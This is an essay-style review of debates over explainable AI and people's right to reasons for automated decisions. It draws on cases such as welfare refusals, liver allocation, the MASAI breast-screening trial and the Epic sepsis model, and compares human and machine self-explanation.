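The objection doesn't require a system to explain itself. Müller thinks people currently want explainable AI to let the humans who use a system explain the decisions they base on it. Baum and colleagues, in a 2022 paper on responsibility, use the phrase "reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence", which fits this aim well. An explanation would be useful if it gave the doctor a consideration she could adopt as her own. She can check a statement such as "The mass has grown by four millimetres since the last scan", weigh it and repeat it to the patient, but she can't use a list of the pixels that raised the score in this way.

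However, such a reason has to be good enough by itself. If the system's recommendation had nothing to do with the growth of the mass, the system's record doesn't show that this much growth calls for surgery. A doctor who cites the growth but relies on the record gives the patient a different reason from the one she acted on.

One scientific community now asks people to give their own reasons for a result even when others can check that it is correct. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting to come with a 20-to-30-minute video in which a human author explains the work. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* (2026), AI tools have made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow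 authors to use AI to prepare slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper because of a poor talk, without considering the paper's technical merits.

The rule requires authors to explain why a proof works, not how a model found it. An author who understands a result can therefore answer fully for it even if it came from an opaque system. But the rule gives the objection only limited support. The programme committee calls its new policies experiments and adopted them partly to keep the number of papers manageable and to avoid talks by people who cannot answer questions. It doesn't suggest that mathematicians should refuse to use a correct theorem because its author couldn't explain it.

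### Planning a life and correcting mistakes

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model for evaluating teachers, to help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and its details were secret, and dismissed teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure the officials could not explain.

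In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people in this position have a moral right to an explanation, whatever the law says. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she holds that a right must protect an important and widespread interest from a real threat, protect it better than anything less would, and place only a tolerable burden on others. The interest here is what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is people's need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives around them and have mistakes corrected. This matters most in institutions that have power over people who cannot avoid them, such as courts and welfare agencies.

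Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that people need only evidence of unfair treatment, which is easier to provide than an explanation. Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was turned down for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, realised that the test might be discriminatory and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not have known what to make of the score. They would need what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, an account of the rule and why the employer thought it was a good one.

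The right she defends requires less than the objection does. She thinks institutions usually owe people a general description of their rules and free experts to help them use it, not a detailed account of each decision. Her example is Robodebt, an Australian programme that sent people notices demanding repayment of welfare benefits. It spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. If a fruit picker earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the programme would assign the picker $1,000 every fortnight and wrongly calculate that she had been overpaid benefits while out of work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could show that their notices were mistaken without learning anything more about their own cases.

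This works because the method was a simple formula that people had not been told about. An opaque system has no such formula to publish. Vredenburgh suggests building a simpler model that imitates the system and explaining that model's rules, but this is open to Rudin's criticism that the simpler model may be wrong about the case in dispute. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems may be too complex to summarize accurately. If such a system imposes serious harms or decides what people are entitled to, she thinks the right prohibits its use when people have no opportunity to learn how to comply.

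### What those in power owe the public

Lazar thinks the duty to explain is owed mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person affected. In his view, good decisions aren't enough to justify power over others. Those in power must also use it within set limits and by proper procedures, and the community must have authorised them. He adds a publicity requirement: any reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether those in power meet these conditions.

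Lazar illustrates the requirement with a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 residents at random as litter constables. The computer notifies them in secret and keeps no record. The next day a constable orders you to pick up litter you did not drop, and cannot show you that the order carries any authority. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give the constables authority and failed. He likewise thinks people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator.

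Because Lazar's duty is to the public, officials can often meet it by explaining a system as a whole. They should be able to say what rules it applies, what data its developers used, who authorised it and who is responsible for its effects. They should also know whether it treats similar people alike and whether a trivial change in someone's data would reverse the outcome. Officials could discover most of this about an opaque system by keeping good records and testing it with altered inputs, so Lazar's theory is more compatible with opaque systems than it first appears. But he also wants decisions to be made for the right reasons, and these tests can rule out some bad reasons without showing that the remaining ones are good.

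He replies to London's comparison with drugs that people can accept a treatment nobody can explain because trials can measure how well it works, because they have grounds to trust their doctors, and because doctors and patients want the same thing. All three conditions may be missing when a government or company uses AI to exercise power. Sometimes there is no correct answer to test the system against, or the decision changes the outcome that would have tested it. If a judge keeps someone in jail because a program predicts a new crime, nobody will learn whether that person would have committed one if released. This seems a good reason to treat a hospital's diagnostic system differently from a court's risk score, but it doesn't exempt all of medicine from the objection, since hospitals also decide who goes without treatment.

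### Who gets a liver

*“Just” accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) applies the objection to rationing. Most countries have given donated livers first to the patients likely to die soonest, using a score called MELD that combines three blood test results. The United Kingdom replaced this with a system that uses seven facts about the donor and 21 about the recipient to predict where each liver will do the most good. Doctors can still see how much weight each fact receives. Neural networks can match livers to patients more accurately, but they don't reveal those weights. Even if developers leave out a patient's ethnicity or place of residence, a combination of other variables may carry the same information and influence who gets the organ.

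Rueda and colleagues agree with London that accuracy matters, since a wasted liver could have saved someone. They call this a concern of outcome-oriented justice. Procedural justice also requires a fair process, and they argue that if nobody can explain the process, nobody can check it for bias or hold anyone accountable for it. A patient who is passed over may die. She wants to know why another patient had the better claim, and she can't learn that from the system's success in making livers last longer.

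However, patients would also die because of a less accurate system, and they have a claim too. Rueda and colleagues cite research by Nussberger and colleagues in which people valued both interpretability and accuracy but tended to choose accuracy when scarce treatments were at stake. In another study, most members of citizens' juries put accuracy first for kidney transplants but explanations first in other settings, such as criminal justice. Rueda and colleagues rightly say that a poll cannot settle an ethical question. But if people would choose the more accurate system before they knew whether they would need an organ, it is harder to argue that using that system wrongs the patients who lose out.

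They do not propose a ban on opaque systems. If three livers are available for three compatible patients, they see less reason to object to an opaque system deciding who gets which, since every patient gets one. When some patients will get nothing, they want hospitals to weigh the loss of an explanation more carefully.

### Justifying a model and contesting a decision

A hospital might have excellent grounds for using a system and still be unable to answer a patient who thinks it has made a mistake about her. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish justifying a model from making its decisions contestable. Justifying a model means justifying its use for everyone it will affect. Experts test and monitor it, and the developers and institutions have to show that it is reliable. Contestability concerns a past decision about one person,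 who can contest it if she has information that can serve as a basis for demanding that someone revoke it. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to require a review, but it doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong.

They imagine a man called Yaojun, whose hospital uses a model to predict chronic fatigue. It rates his risk as high because he is vegan. This makes sense in general, since vegan diets often contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. If the model is right 95% of the time, he needs to show that he is probably among the 5% it gets wrong. The accuracy rate can't help him show this. He needs to know that his diet caused the high rating, and enough medicine to see why it shouldn't have.

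He might learn this from a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "the bank would have approved your loan if you had earned $5,000 more". Software can find such changes without anyone understanding the model. But many of these explanations are true at once, and the institution may choose one that is no help in challenging the decision. It might tell a rejected job applicant that she would have got an interview if she had a doctorate, without telling her that she would also have got one if she were a white man.

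Checking for discrimination can also take many counterfactuals. Huang and Grote point out that a model might reject an applicant who would have succeeded as a white man, even though changing only her race or only her sex would have made no difference. With ten yes-or-no characteristics that the model should ignore, there are 1,023 combinations to try. Counterfactuals are not an efficient way to find simple errors either. If a bank refuses a woman a mortgage because its records overstate her debts, the best remedy is to show her the records and ask whether they are correct.

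Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with the help of a caseworker who knows the law and the subject. The limit is necessary because someone with unlimited questions could reconstruct the model or extract private information from it. They admit this would be expensive and might require more openness than institutions now offer. It would also leave some mistakes undiscovered, since people may not know which facts about themselves are relevant.

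### Whether a record bears on the case

One reply is that a system's record bears on more than the system itself. A record can be a higher-order reason, meaning a reason to think that there are good grounds for something even if one cannot state them. Patients rely on such reasons whenever they follow a cardiologist's advice without understanding it. Huang and Grote compare public reliance on tested models with trust in science, where experts do the checking and everyone else is entitled to assurance that the experts have done it properly.

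Mirai's results show that this reply is at least partly correct. Screening found cancer in about 3% of the women the program flagged, compared with 0.2% of the others. Because a flag depends on the woman's own mammogram, the flag and this record together are a reason to be more concerned about her in particular. The claim that a record provides no information about the individual case is therefore false as stated.

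A revised form of the objection still holds, because a system's record is the same reason for everyone who receives the same output. Suppose a welfare agency's system has refused 1,000 claims, and 950 of the refusals were correct. The agency can tell all 1,000 claimants, including the 50 who should have been paid, that its refusals are 95% accurate. The comparison with a cardiologist also fails here, because a patient who doubts the cardiologist's advice can usually ask what she based it on, but nobody can answer that question for an opaque system.

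How much this matters depends on whether the person affected can point to something unusual about their case. If nobody knows of anything unusual, the record may be the best reason available, and citing it is not evasive. Once Yaojun mentions his thalassaemia, the hospital can no longer answer by repeating the figure, because he has given a specific reason to think it doesn't apply to him. The hospital has to look into that reason or show that the model was accurate for people with his condition.

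### Institutions that answer for their systems

Another reply is that an answer need not always concern the individual case. Rueda and colleagues take up a proposal by Theunissen and Browning that hospitals should give institutional explanations. A hospital would tell patients why it adopted a system despite its opacity, what its developers did to avoid unfair bias and which ethical principles guide its use. The hospital could give this answer without knowing how the system reached any particular output.

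London offers a similar account of accountability. He worries that experts could use an opaque system to impose their own preferences on patients, which he sees as a form of domination, or subjection to someone else's arbitrary power. He thinks restricting each system to validated tasks would prevent this by letting people rely on it because it is the most effective option, not because an expert tells them to.

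An institution can be held answerable for how it tests and monitors a system. If it skipped the tests or ignored a run of errors, it has done something wrong, and others can blame it and make it change. In some respects it is a better target for complaints than a junior doctor or clerk who had no say in buying the system. But validation doesn't prevent arbitrary power in every case. A system could pass every test and still make a mistake about someone who has no means of correcting it, which would leave that person at the institution's mercy.

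Some philosophers nevertheless think that institutional safeguards are all that most people can claim. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that people have no right to most kinds of explanation in most cases. Grote had earlier argued with Norbert Paulo that lay people are unlikely to understand algorithmic explanations well enough to use them, and that independent bodies should certify models as safe. He and Huang now object that relying on such bodies alone takes away people's ability to act for themselves. Both points have force, since an explanation that nobody can use offers no protection, but a certificate gives a person with a legitimate complaint no way to pursue it.

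### A flagged scan and a refused claim

If a woman asks why the hospital has offered her an immediate reading of her mammogram, the hospital can cite Mirai's record with scores like hers and tell her that she may decline. This is a good answer even though nobody can say what in the image produced her score, because the score leads only to an earlier reading and the radiologist can give ordinary medical reasons for whatever happens next.

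The eight women whose cancers Mirai did not flag might have a stronger complaint, since others went ahead of them. But the hospital can answer them too, as long as they waited no longer than they would have without the program. An institutional explanation is enough for a decision of this kind, but it would not be enough if the hospital operated on flagged women without anyone examining them further.

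A refused benefit claim is different. Vredenburgh describes an Indiana pilot scheme that automated decisions about who could receive welfare. People received notices refusing their claims for "failure to cooperate". State senator Vi Simpson complained that claimants could once call a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing, but now had nobody to call. Suppose an opaque system refuses a claim for this reason, 95% of its refusals are correct, and the claimant insists that she sent everything.

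She could accept that the agency chose its system carefully and still say that it has made a mistake. The agency's record gives it a reason to suspect that something is missing from her file, but someone can open the file and check. A clerk who finds an unsigned form can give her a complete answer without an explanation of how the system works, and she can then sign the form.

Giving reasons may also leave fewer people wrongly refused, even if the process is less accurate. Suppose that in every 1,000 refusals, the system wrongly refuses 50 people and only 10 of them win on appeal, because the rest don't know what to challenge. Suppose also that caseworkers wrongly refuse 80 but explain each refusal, and 60 of those 80 win on appeal. Then 40 people remain wrongly refused under the system, compared with 20 under the caseworkers. This advantage would disappear if few people appealed, which is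 why Vredenburgh wants people who are refused to have free expert help.

But the main reason to open the file is that the claimant's right to the benefit depends on whether she meets the conditions, not on how likely people with her data are to meet them. If nothing is missing and she qualifies, the agency owes her the money, no matter how often it has been right about other people.

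## Whether human decisions meet the standard asked of machines

A caseworker who explains why she refused a welfare claim may be wrong about the reason. Comparing an opaque system with caseworkers who explain each refusal assumes that their explanations are worth having. If people often misreport the causes of their own decisions, it seems unfair to reject a machine because nobody can explain how it reached its output.

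### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people ask for more transparency from machines than from one another because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. They criticise a UK House of Lords committee that wanted to rule out any AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. They argue that people can't meet this standard either. For example, an applicant's clothes and grooming may sway a loan officer within seconds without the officer realising it.

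Judges have to give reasons, but appeal courts rarely reopen a judge's view of whether a witness was credible. Research that Zerilli and colleagues cite found that prejudicial media coverage affects judges about as much as jurors. London makes a similar point about medicine, where patients often differ from the people in trials and doctors have to judge how age or other illnesses will alter a treatment's effects. He compares the doctor's brain to a neural network whose associations are hidden from everyone else, and adds that software is at least easier to test and improve.

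Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports the view of Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that people object more to opaque machines than to opaque human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Zerilli and colleagues still want explanations from machines, but of the kind people give one another. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explaining behaviour by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday night, her friends want to hear that she is saving for a home, and a record of her neurons would be useless to them. Likewise, a motorist who is refused the cheapest insurance may want to know that she would have qualified if she had driven less at night.

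On this view, the standard should depend on the stakes, not on who or what decides. Parole decisions need regular performance checks whether a judge or a program makes them. Zerilli and colleagues would accept a stricter standard for machines that could do far better than people, but they knew of nobody who had argued that machines could be more transparent.

### What people know about their own choices

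In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices and mostly work out their explanations afterwards. Later experiments on "choice blindness" seemed to support them. Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to present the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) reports that most participants did not notice the switch and sincerely defended a choice they had not made.

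The experiment shows that people can sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with any choice they made, but not how often this happens when nobody is tricking them. As Peters points out, it also does not show that these participants would have explained their original choice wrongly, because nobody had asked them to explain it.

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested self-knowledge more directly, using five studies with 1,144 people. In three, participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. In the other two, observers looked at one participant's choices and tried to work out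 that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. The table gives the average correlation between reported and estimated weights, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Choices | Reports by the people who chose | Reports by observers |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.32 |

The average was 0.86 in a second study of homes, which had no observers. Decision scientists asked to predict the results for homes had guessed 0.44 on average. Many participants had considered only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding these participants lowered the averages in the two studies of homes only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at reporting how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified their method correctly, whereas about 17% would have done so by guessing.

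These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that people know almost nothing about how they choose. But the conditions made it easier for participants to explain their choices accurately. The attributes were on the screen, the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose, and few people have a motive to lie about why they prefer a film. A radiologist looking at a scan has no list of nine attributes, and a loan officer may not want to admit to favouring well-dressed applicants. So Zerilli and colleagues may still be right about snap judgements, even if people can explain more deliberate choices quite well.

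### A fault that beliefs and desires do not reveal

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) defend a double standard for humans and machines. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. Software that adjusted the plane's angle relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. In Dennett's terms, the software "believed" that the plane was climbing, but that description omits the fact engineers most need to know, that a single faulty sensor could bring the plane down.

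Human behaviour sometimes needs this kind of explanation too. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, nobody should look for the person's reasons. But scientists usually can't trace a decision to the brain's wiring or change that wiring, whereas engineers can inspect and redesign software. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we should generally ask more of machines, because we can find out more about them and are responsible for how they work.

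The point about responsibility is convincing, but nobody can read a learned network like Mirai the way engineers could read the aircraft's software. Günther and Kasirzadeh, who discuss such networks separately, say that a network that recognises dogs may rely on arithmetic combinations of pixels that match no ordinary concept. Nobody can then say what the network "believes", and people can explain only its design.

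That explanation would usually be useless to a patient. Facts like the reliance on one sensor would be more useful, such as which inputs a system depends on and what happens if one of them is wrong. Developers can often establish these facts by testing the system, even if it is opaque. The argument therefore supports disclosing how a system was built and tested more strongly than it supports demanding a reason for every output.

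### Stated reasons as commitments

Peters defends human explanations even if they begin as mistakes. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant because of his accent but sincerely blames his lack of experience. She is then under pressure to stick to that reason, since colleagues may criticise her if she hires somebody equally inexperienced. As a result, experience can become the real basis for her later decisions, even though it wasn't the basis for the first.

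A post hoc explanation does not affect an opaque system in this way. Peters imagines a program that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and a separate explanation method that cites age because age and ethnicity are correlated in the data. The program will keep using ethnicity, and the explanation will remain wrong until somebody notices and corrects it.

Follow-up experiments on choice blindness offer some support for Peters. When participants chose between the same faces again, those the experimenters had tricked tended to pick the face they had defended. Strandberg and colleagues misled people about how they had rated a political statement. Many then adopted the view they had supposedly expressed, and the change lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for that view.

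But a trick had led these people to give the reasons they then acted on. Such consistency doesn't make a recruiter fair, and the first applicant still has a false account of why she rejected him. Peters also argues that people must usually act in line with their stated reasons, because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. This is weak evidence, since a rejected applicant rarely learns how the recruiter treated anyone else.

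A reason also commits someone to very little if they can invent a new one for the next case. *Explainability Through Systematicity* makes this point about AI, arguing that justifications should be consistent with one another and rest on as few principles as possible. A chatbot that can always invent a new reason could defend every output without being bound by anything it had said before.

Chatbots are a slight exception to Peters's contrast. A chatbot generates each answer from the conversation so far, so a reason it gives can influence what it says next. But that influence normally ends with the conversation. If a chatbot tells one doctor that a patient is too frail for surgery, that exchange won't make it apply the same test to another doctor's patient unless somebody has arranged for it to.

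### Institutions that make up for individual minds

In response to the double-standard charge, the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, whose view Peters discusses, argues that people do not make important public decisions alone. Courts and other institutions have rules and checks that can compensate for the limits of individual minds. Maclure relies on John Rawls's idea of public reason, which requires those who exercise public power to justify it in terms that citizens with different values could accept. He concludes that the law should require organisations to show that they can explain and justify automated decisions affecting people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities.

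Zerilli and colleagues doubt that involving more people guarantees better reasons. They cite an experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if she said "because I have to make copies", even though this gave them no reason to let her go first. They admit that a queue is very different from a high-level committee.

An appeal court can use a judge's reasons without knowing whether they caused the decision. If the judge misstated the law or relied on a fact that the evidence contradicts, the court can find the mistake in the written reasons. It would learn much less from an accurate report that the judge had disliked the defendant's manner, which would show only that a different judge should hear the case.

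Outsiders can sometimes explain a decision when the person who made it can't. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* argues that familiar social norms make human decisions easier to understand than those of AI, even when the people involved cannot explain their own decisions. Someone who knows that lenders tend to be prejudiced against scruffy applicants can suspect a loan officer of this prejudice even if the officer sincerely denies it. Researchers are building up similar knowledge of neural networks, such as their tendency to rely on markers at the edge of an X-ray, but a network can also learn patterns that no person would think to look for.

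### Comparing machines with doctors as they are

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making*, agree with Zerilli and colleagues that AI should be compared with real doctors. An ideal doctor would deduce each diagnosis from known causes, but real doctors are often short of time and use heuristics, rules of thumb that ignore some of the evidence. They may then be able to explain why they used a particular heuristic but not fully justify the diagnosis from the evidence.

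Kempt and colleagues nevertheless see a reason to ask more of AI. A doctor chooses to use a heuristic and can abandon it if the result looks unreliable, so she can take responsibility for relying on it. She may not have that choice with an AI system, because it often produces the data she uses to make her diagnosis. They argue that this difference justifies a higher standard for AI, so it is not a double standard. They would apply it mainly when regulators certify a system, and would require the system to outperform people. Doctors and patients would then receive information about its reliability, much like the leaflet in a packet of medicine.

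The difference Kempt and colleagues rely on depends on how a hospital uses the system. A radiologist can read a mammogram herself whether or not Mirai has flagged it, so she has the choice that they think is missing. Comparing machines with current practice also sets a low bar wherever that practice is poor. *Justice and the normative standards of explainability in healthcare* (Kempt, Freyer and Nagel, 2022) examines the tendency to lower standards in particular settings and defends a relative standard that is still ambitious.

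### If people explain themselves badly

Even if doctors are poor at reporting what caused their decisions, machines may still need to be explained, since we could ask for better explanations from both. Doctors may also be able to justify decisions whose causes they misreport. For example, a doctor may misremember what first made her suspect cancer but still point to a growing mass that warrants a biopsy.

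The psychological evidence is a better argument for testing people as we test machines, though such testing is difficult. If a doctor makes 10 errors in 200 cases, her underlying error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. A program that makes 1,000 errors in 20,000 cases has a rate close to 5%. A hospital can also run the program twice on the same records, changing only the patient's ethnicity, but a doctor shown both versions may remember the first.

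Someone who puts accuracy first could conclude that we ask people for reasons largely because we can't test them properly, and that a well-tested machine doesn't need to give any. This is a good argument if reasons serve only to show how often someone is right. But a claimant who insists that she sent every form can't use a precise error rate to show that the decision in her case was wrong.

A commitment to a stated reason does help the claimant. If a caseworker says that a signature is missing, the agency should reconsider once the claimant has signed. The agency could make the same commitment while using an opaque system, by adopting a stated reason as its own and overruling the system whenever that reason does not apply. This would not require an explanation of how the system works. However, the agency would lose some accuracy in cases where the system was right for a reason nobody had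 identified.

### Whether reasons predict later decisions

Peters's argument implies that people's stated reasons should help others predict what they will do next. In 2022 he knew of no study that had compared human and AI explanations in this respect. A study could ask doctors and AI systems to decide a set of cases and give reasons, then have observers predict their decisions in new cases. Some observers would see only the earlier decisions, while others would also see the reasons.

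Suppose observers could predict 70% of a doctor's later decisions from her record alone and 85% when they also knew her reasons. For an AI system, suppose the figures were 80% and 82%. The system would be more predictable from its record, but the doctor's reasons would improve the predictions much more. The new cases would have to include some in which the stated reason and the suspected cause would lead to different decisions. Otherwise, an explanation that cited age could appear to predict the decisions of a program that was really using ethnicity.

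*Self-Interpretability* (2025) provides part of the comparison for language models, using a measure similar to that of Morris and colleagues. The researchers had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, choose on behalf of various characters, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. They estimated how much weight the model gave each attribute and asked it to report those weights. The correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.46, rising to 0.71 after the researchers trained the model on other examples to report its weights more accurately.

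The trained model's figure falls between those for people choosing films and homes, but the tasks were too different to show whether the model or people explain their choices better. The model might also have guessed some weights from what it knew about the characters, much as the observers guessed at other people's. Both studies compared reports with weights estimated from a set of choices, without testing whether the reports predicted later ones. The effect of training does suggest that any advantage people have in describing their choices may not last. It doesn't show whether a model would stand by its description in the next case, which is the advantage Peters claims for people.

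## What testing has shown in practice

People who put accuracy first can accept a system that can't describe its own choices correctly, as long as someone has tested it and the results predict how well it will work once doctors rely on it. Some systems now have strong evidence of this kind, but most have very little.

### The MASAI breast-screening trial

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammogram screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in European screening programmes, and radiologists are in short supply. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening supported by Transpara, a program that gives each mammogram a risk score and marks suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read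 the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. These cancers are often aggressive, and a good screening programme has few of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The table combines them with the counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

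| | Screening with AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%.

ecancer's report presents the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the trial did not establish a reduction. With so few interval cancers, the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, and it passed that test narrowly. So the trial shows that a screening programme can save almost half of its radiologists' reading without a large increase in missed cancers, which is valuable even if the number of missed cancers stays the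 same.

The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance, but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here counts interval cancers as missed. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Because the women were randomly assigned to groups, most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light in that time without AI. Finding them early may have saved some women from dangerous tumours later, but other women may have been treated for tumours that would never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

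In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the score by itself determined only whether a second radiologist would read it too. MASAI still relied on an opaque output, because most women lost a second reader due to a score that nobody could explain. But that is very different from recalling a woman, or sending her home, because of the score alone. Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI.

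Researchers have also tested AI without a human reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI alone detected about 98% as many breast cancers as standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez describes a trial in which a program checked 900 people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease that damages the eye, without a specialist reviewing the images. It identified 87.2% of those who had the disease and cleared 90.7% of those who did not. These results support acting on an output alone when the next step is a referral. But both trials measured detection, so they don't show whether patients kept their sight or lived longer.

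MASAI's result may also not hold everywhere. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the researchers did not record ethnicity. The software has since changed. When researchers ran two versions on the same kind of past mammograms, the newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. That looks like an improvement, but a hospital that installs the newer version will be using software that the trial did not test.

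### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model before testing it independently. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many US hospitals use, released the model in 2018. It calculated a score from each patient's records several times an hour and alerted staff when the score was high. Epic reported that, 76% to 83% of the time, the model ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not.

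In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. When a stay with sepsis was compared with one without, the model gave the sepsis stay the higher risk score 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. It raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 whom staff had not treated promptly.

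Much of the gap arose because the two sides counted different things as correct predictions. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of little clinical use. A hospital that read only the company's figure would not have learned how well the tool worked for clinicians.

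### Learned shortcuts

A learned shortcut is a pattern that produces correct outputs in the data but will not help, or will stop working, when people use the system. The networks that detected COVID-19 partly from markers on X-rays had learned one. The Epic model had a less obvious shortcut, because its inputs included treatments such as antibiotics. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score may rise in response, and the patient may meet the formal definition of sepsis an hour later. The prediction would then count as correct, although the doctor had suspected sepsis before the score rose.

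Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's success came from such cases. Across 77,582 hospital stays, they counted only the predictions made before certain points in each patient's care.

| Predictions counted | How often the model ranked a patient with sepsis higher |
|---|---|
| All predictions up to discharge | 87% |
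| Those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Those made before staff also ordered a test or treatment for sepsis | 47% |

Before doctors had acted, the model was no better at telling who would develop sepsis than guessing, which would score 50%. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors acted before the patient met the criteria for it. The model's score may have dropped partly because the records contain little early in a stay, but an early warning has to work with the information available then.

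Both sides of the dispute about opacity can draw on this case. The first Epic model was a form of logistic regression, so its calculation was simple, though proprietary. Anyone who saw antibiotics on the list of inputs could have suspected the problem, just as the doctors in the pneumonia project recognised the problem with asthma. This supports Rudin's view that people should be able to read such models. But the list would not have shown how much damage the input did. Kamran and colleagues found that out by identifying when a prediction would be useful and testing the model's scores at that point.

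### When the patients change

Distribution shift can worsen a system's performance even if it has learned no shortcuts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the Epic model's alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the alerts, and the hospital switched them off.

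The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the additional alerts may have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. Even so, staff had to respond to more than twice as many alerts per patient, often for a viral illness that their bacterial sepsis procedures weren't suited to.

Slower changes can also make a model less accurate. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model built on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010. Researchers then applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had with the earlier patients.

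Some systems remain accurate when they move to new sites. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested a different sepsis program at four sites in a community health system. The program ranked patients correctly between 91% and 96% of the time. A hospital could not have predicted from the two programs' reported accuracy which one would perform well at a new site.

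### What Epic and the hospitals did next

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can train on its own patients' data. The new version also uses an international consensus definition of sepsis. That definition did not exist when Epic developed the first version, according to a company statement in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*.

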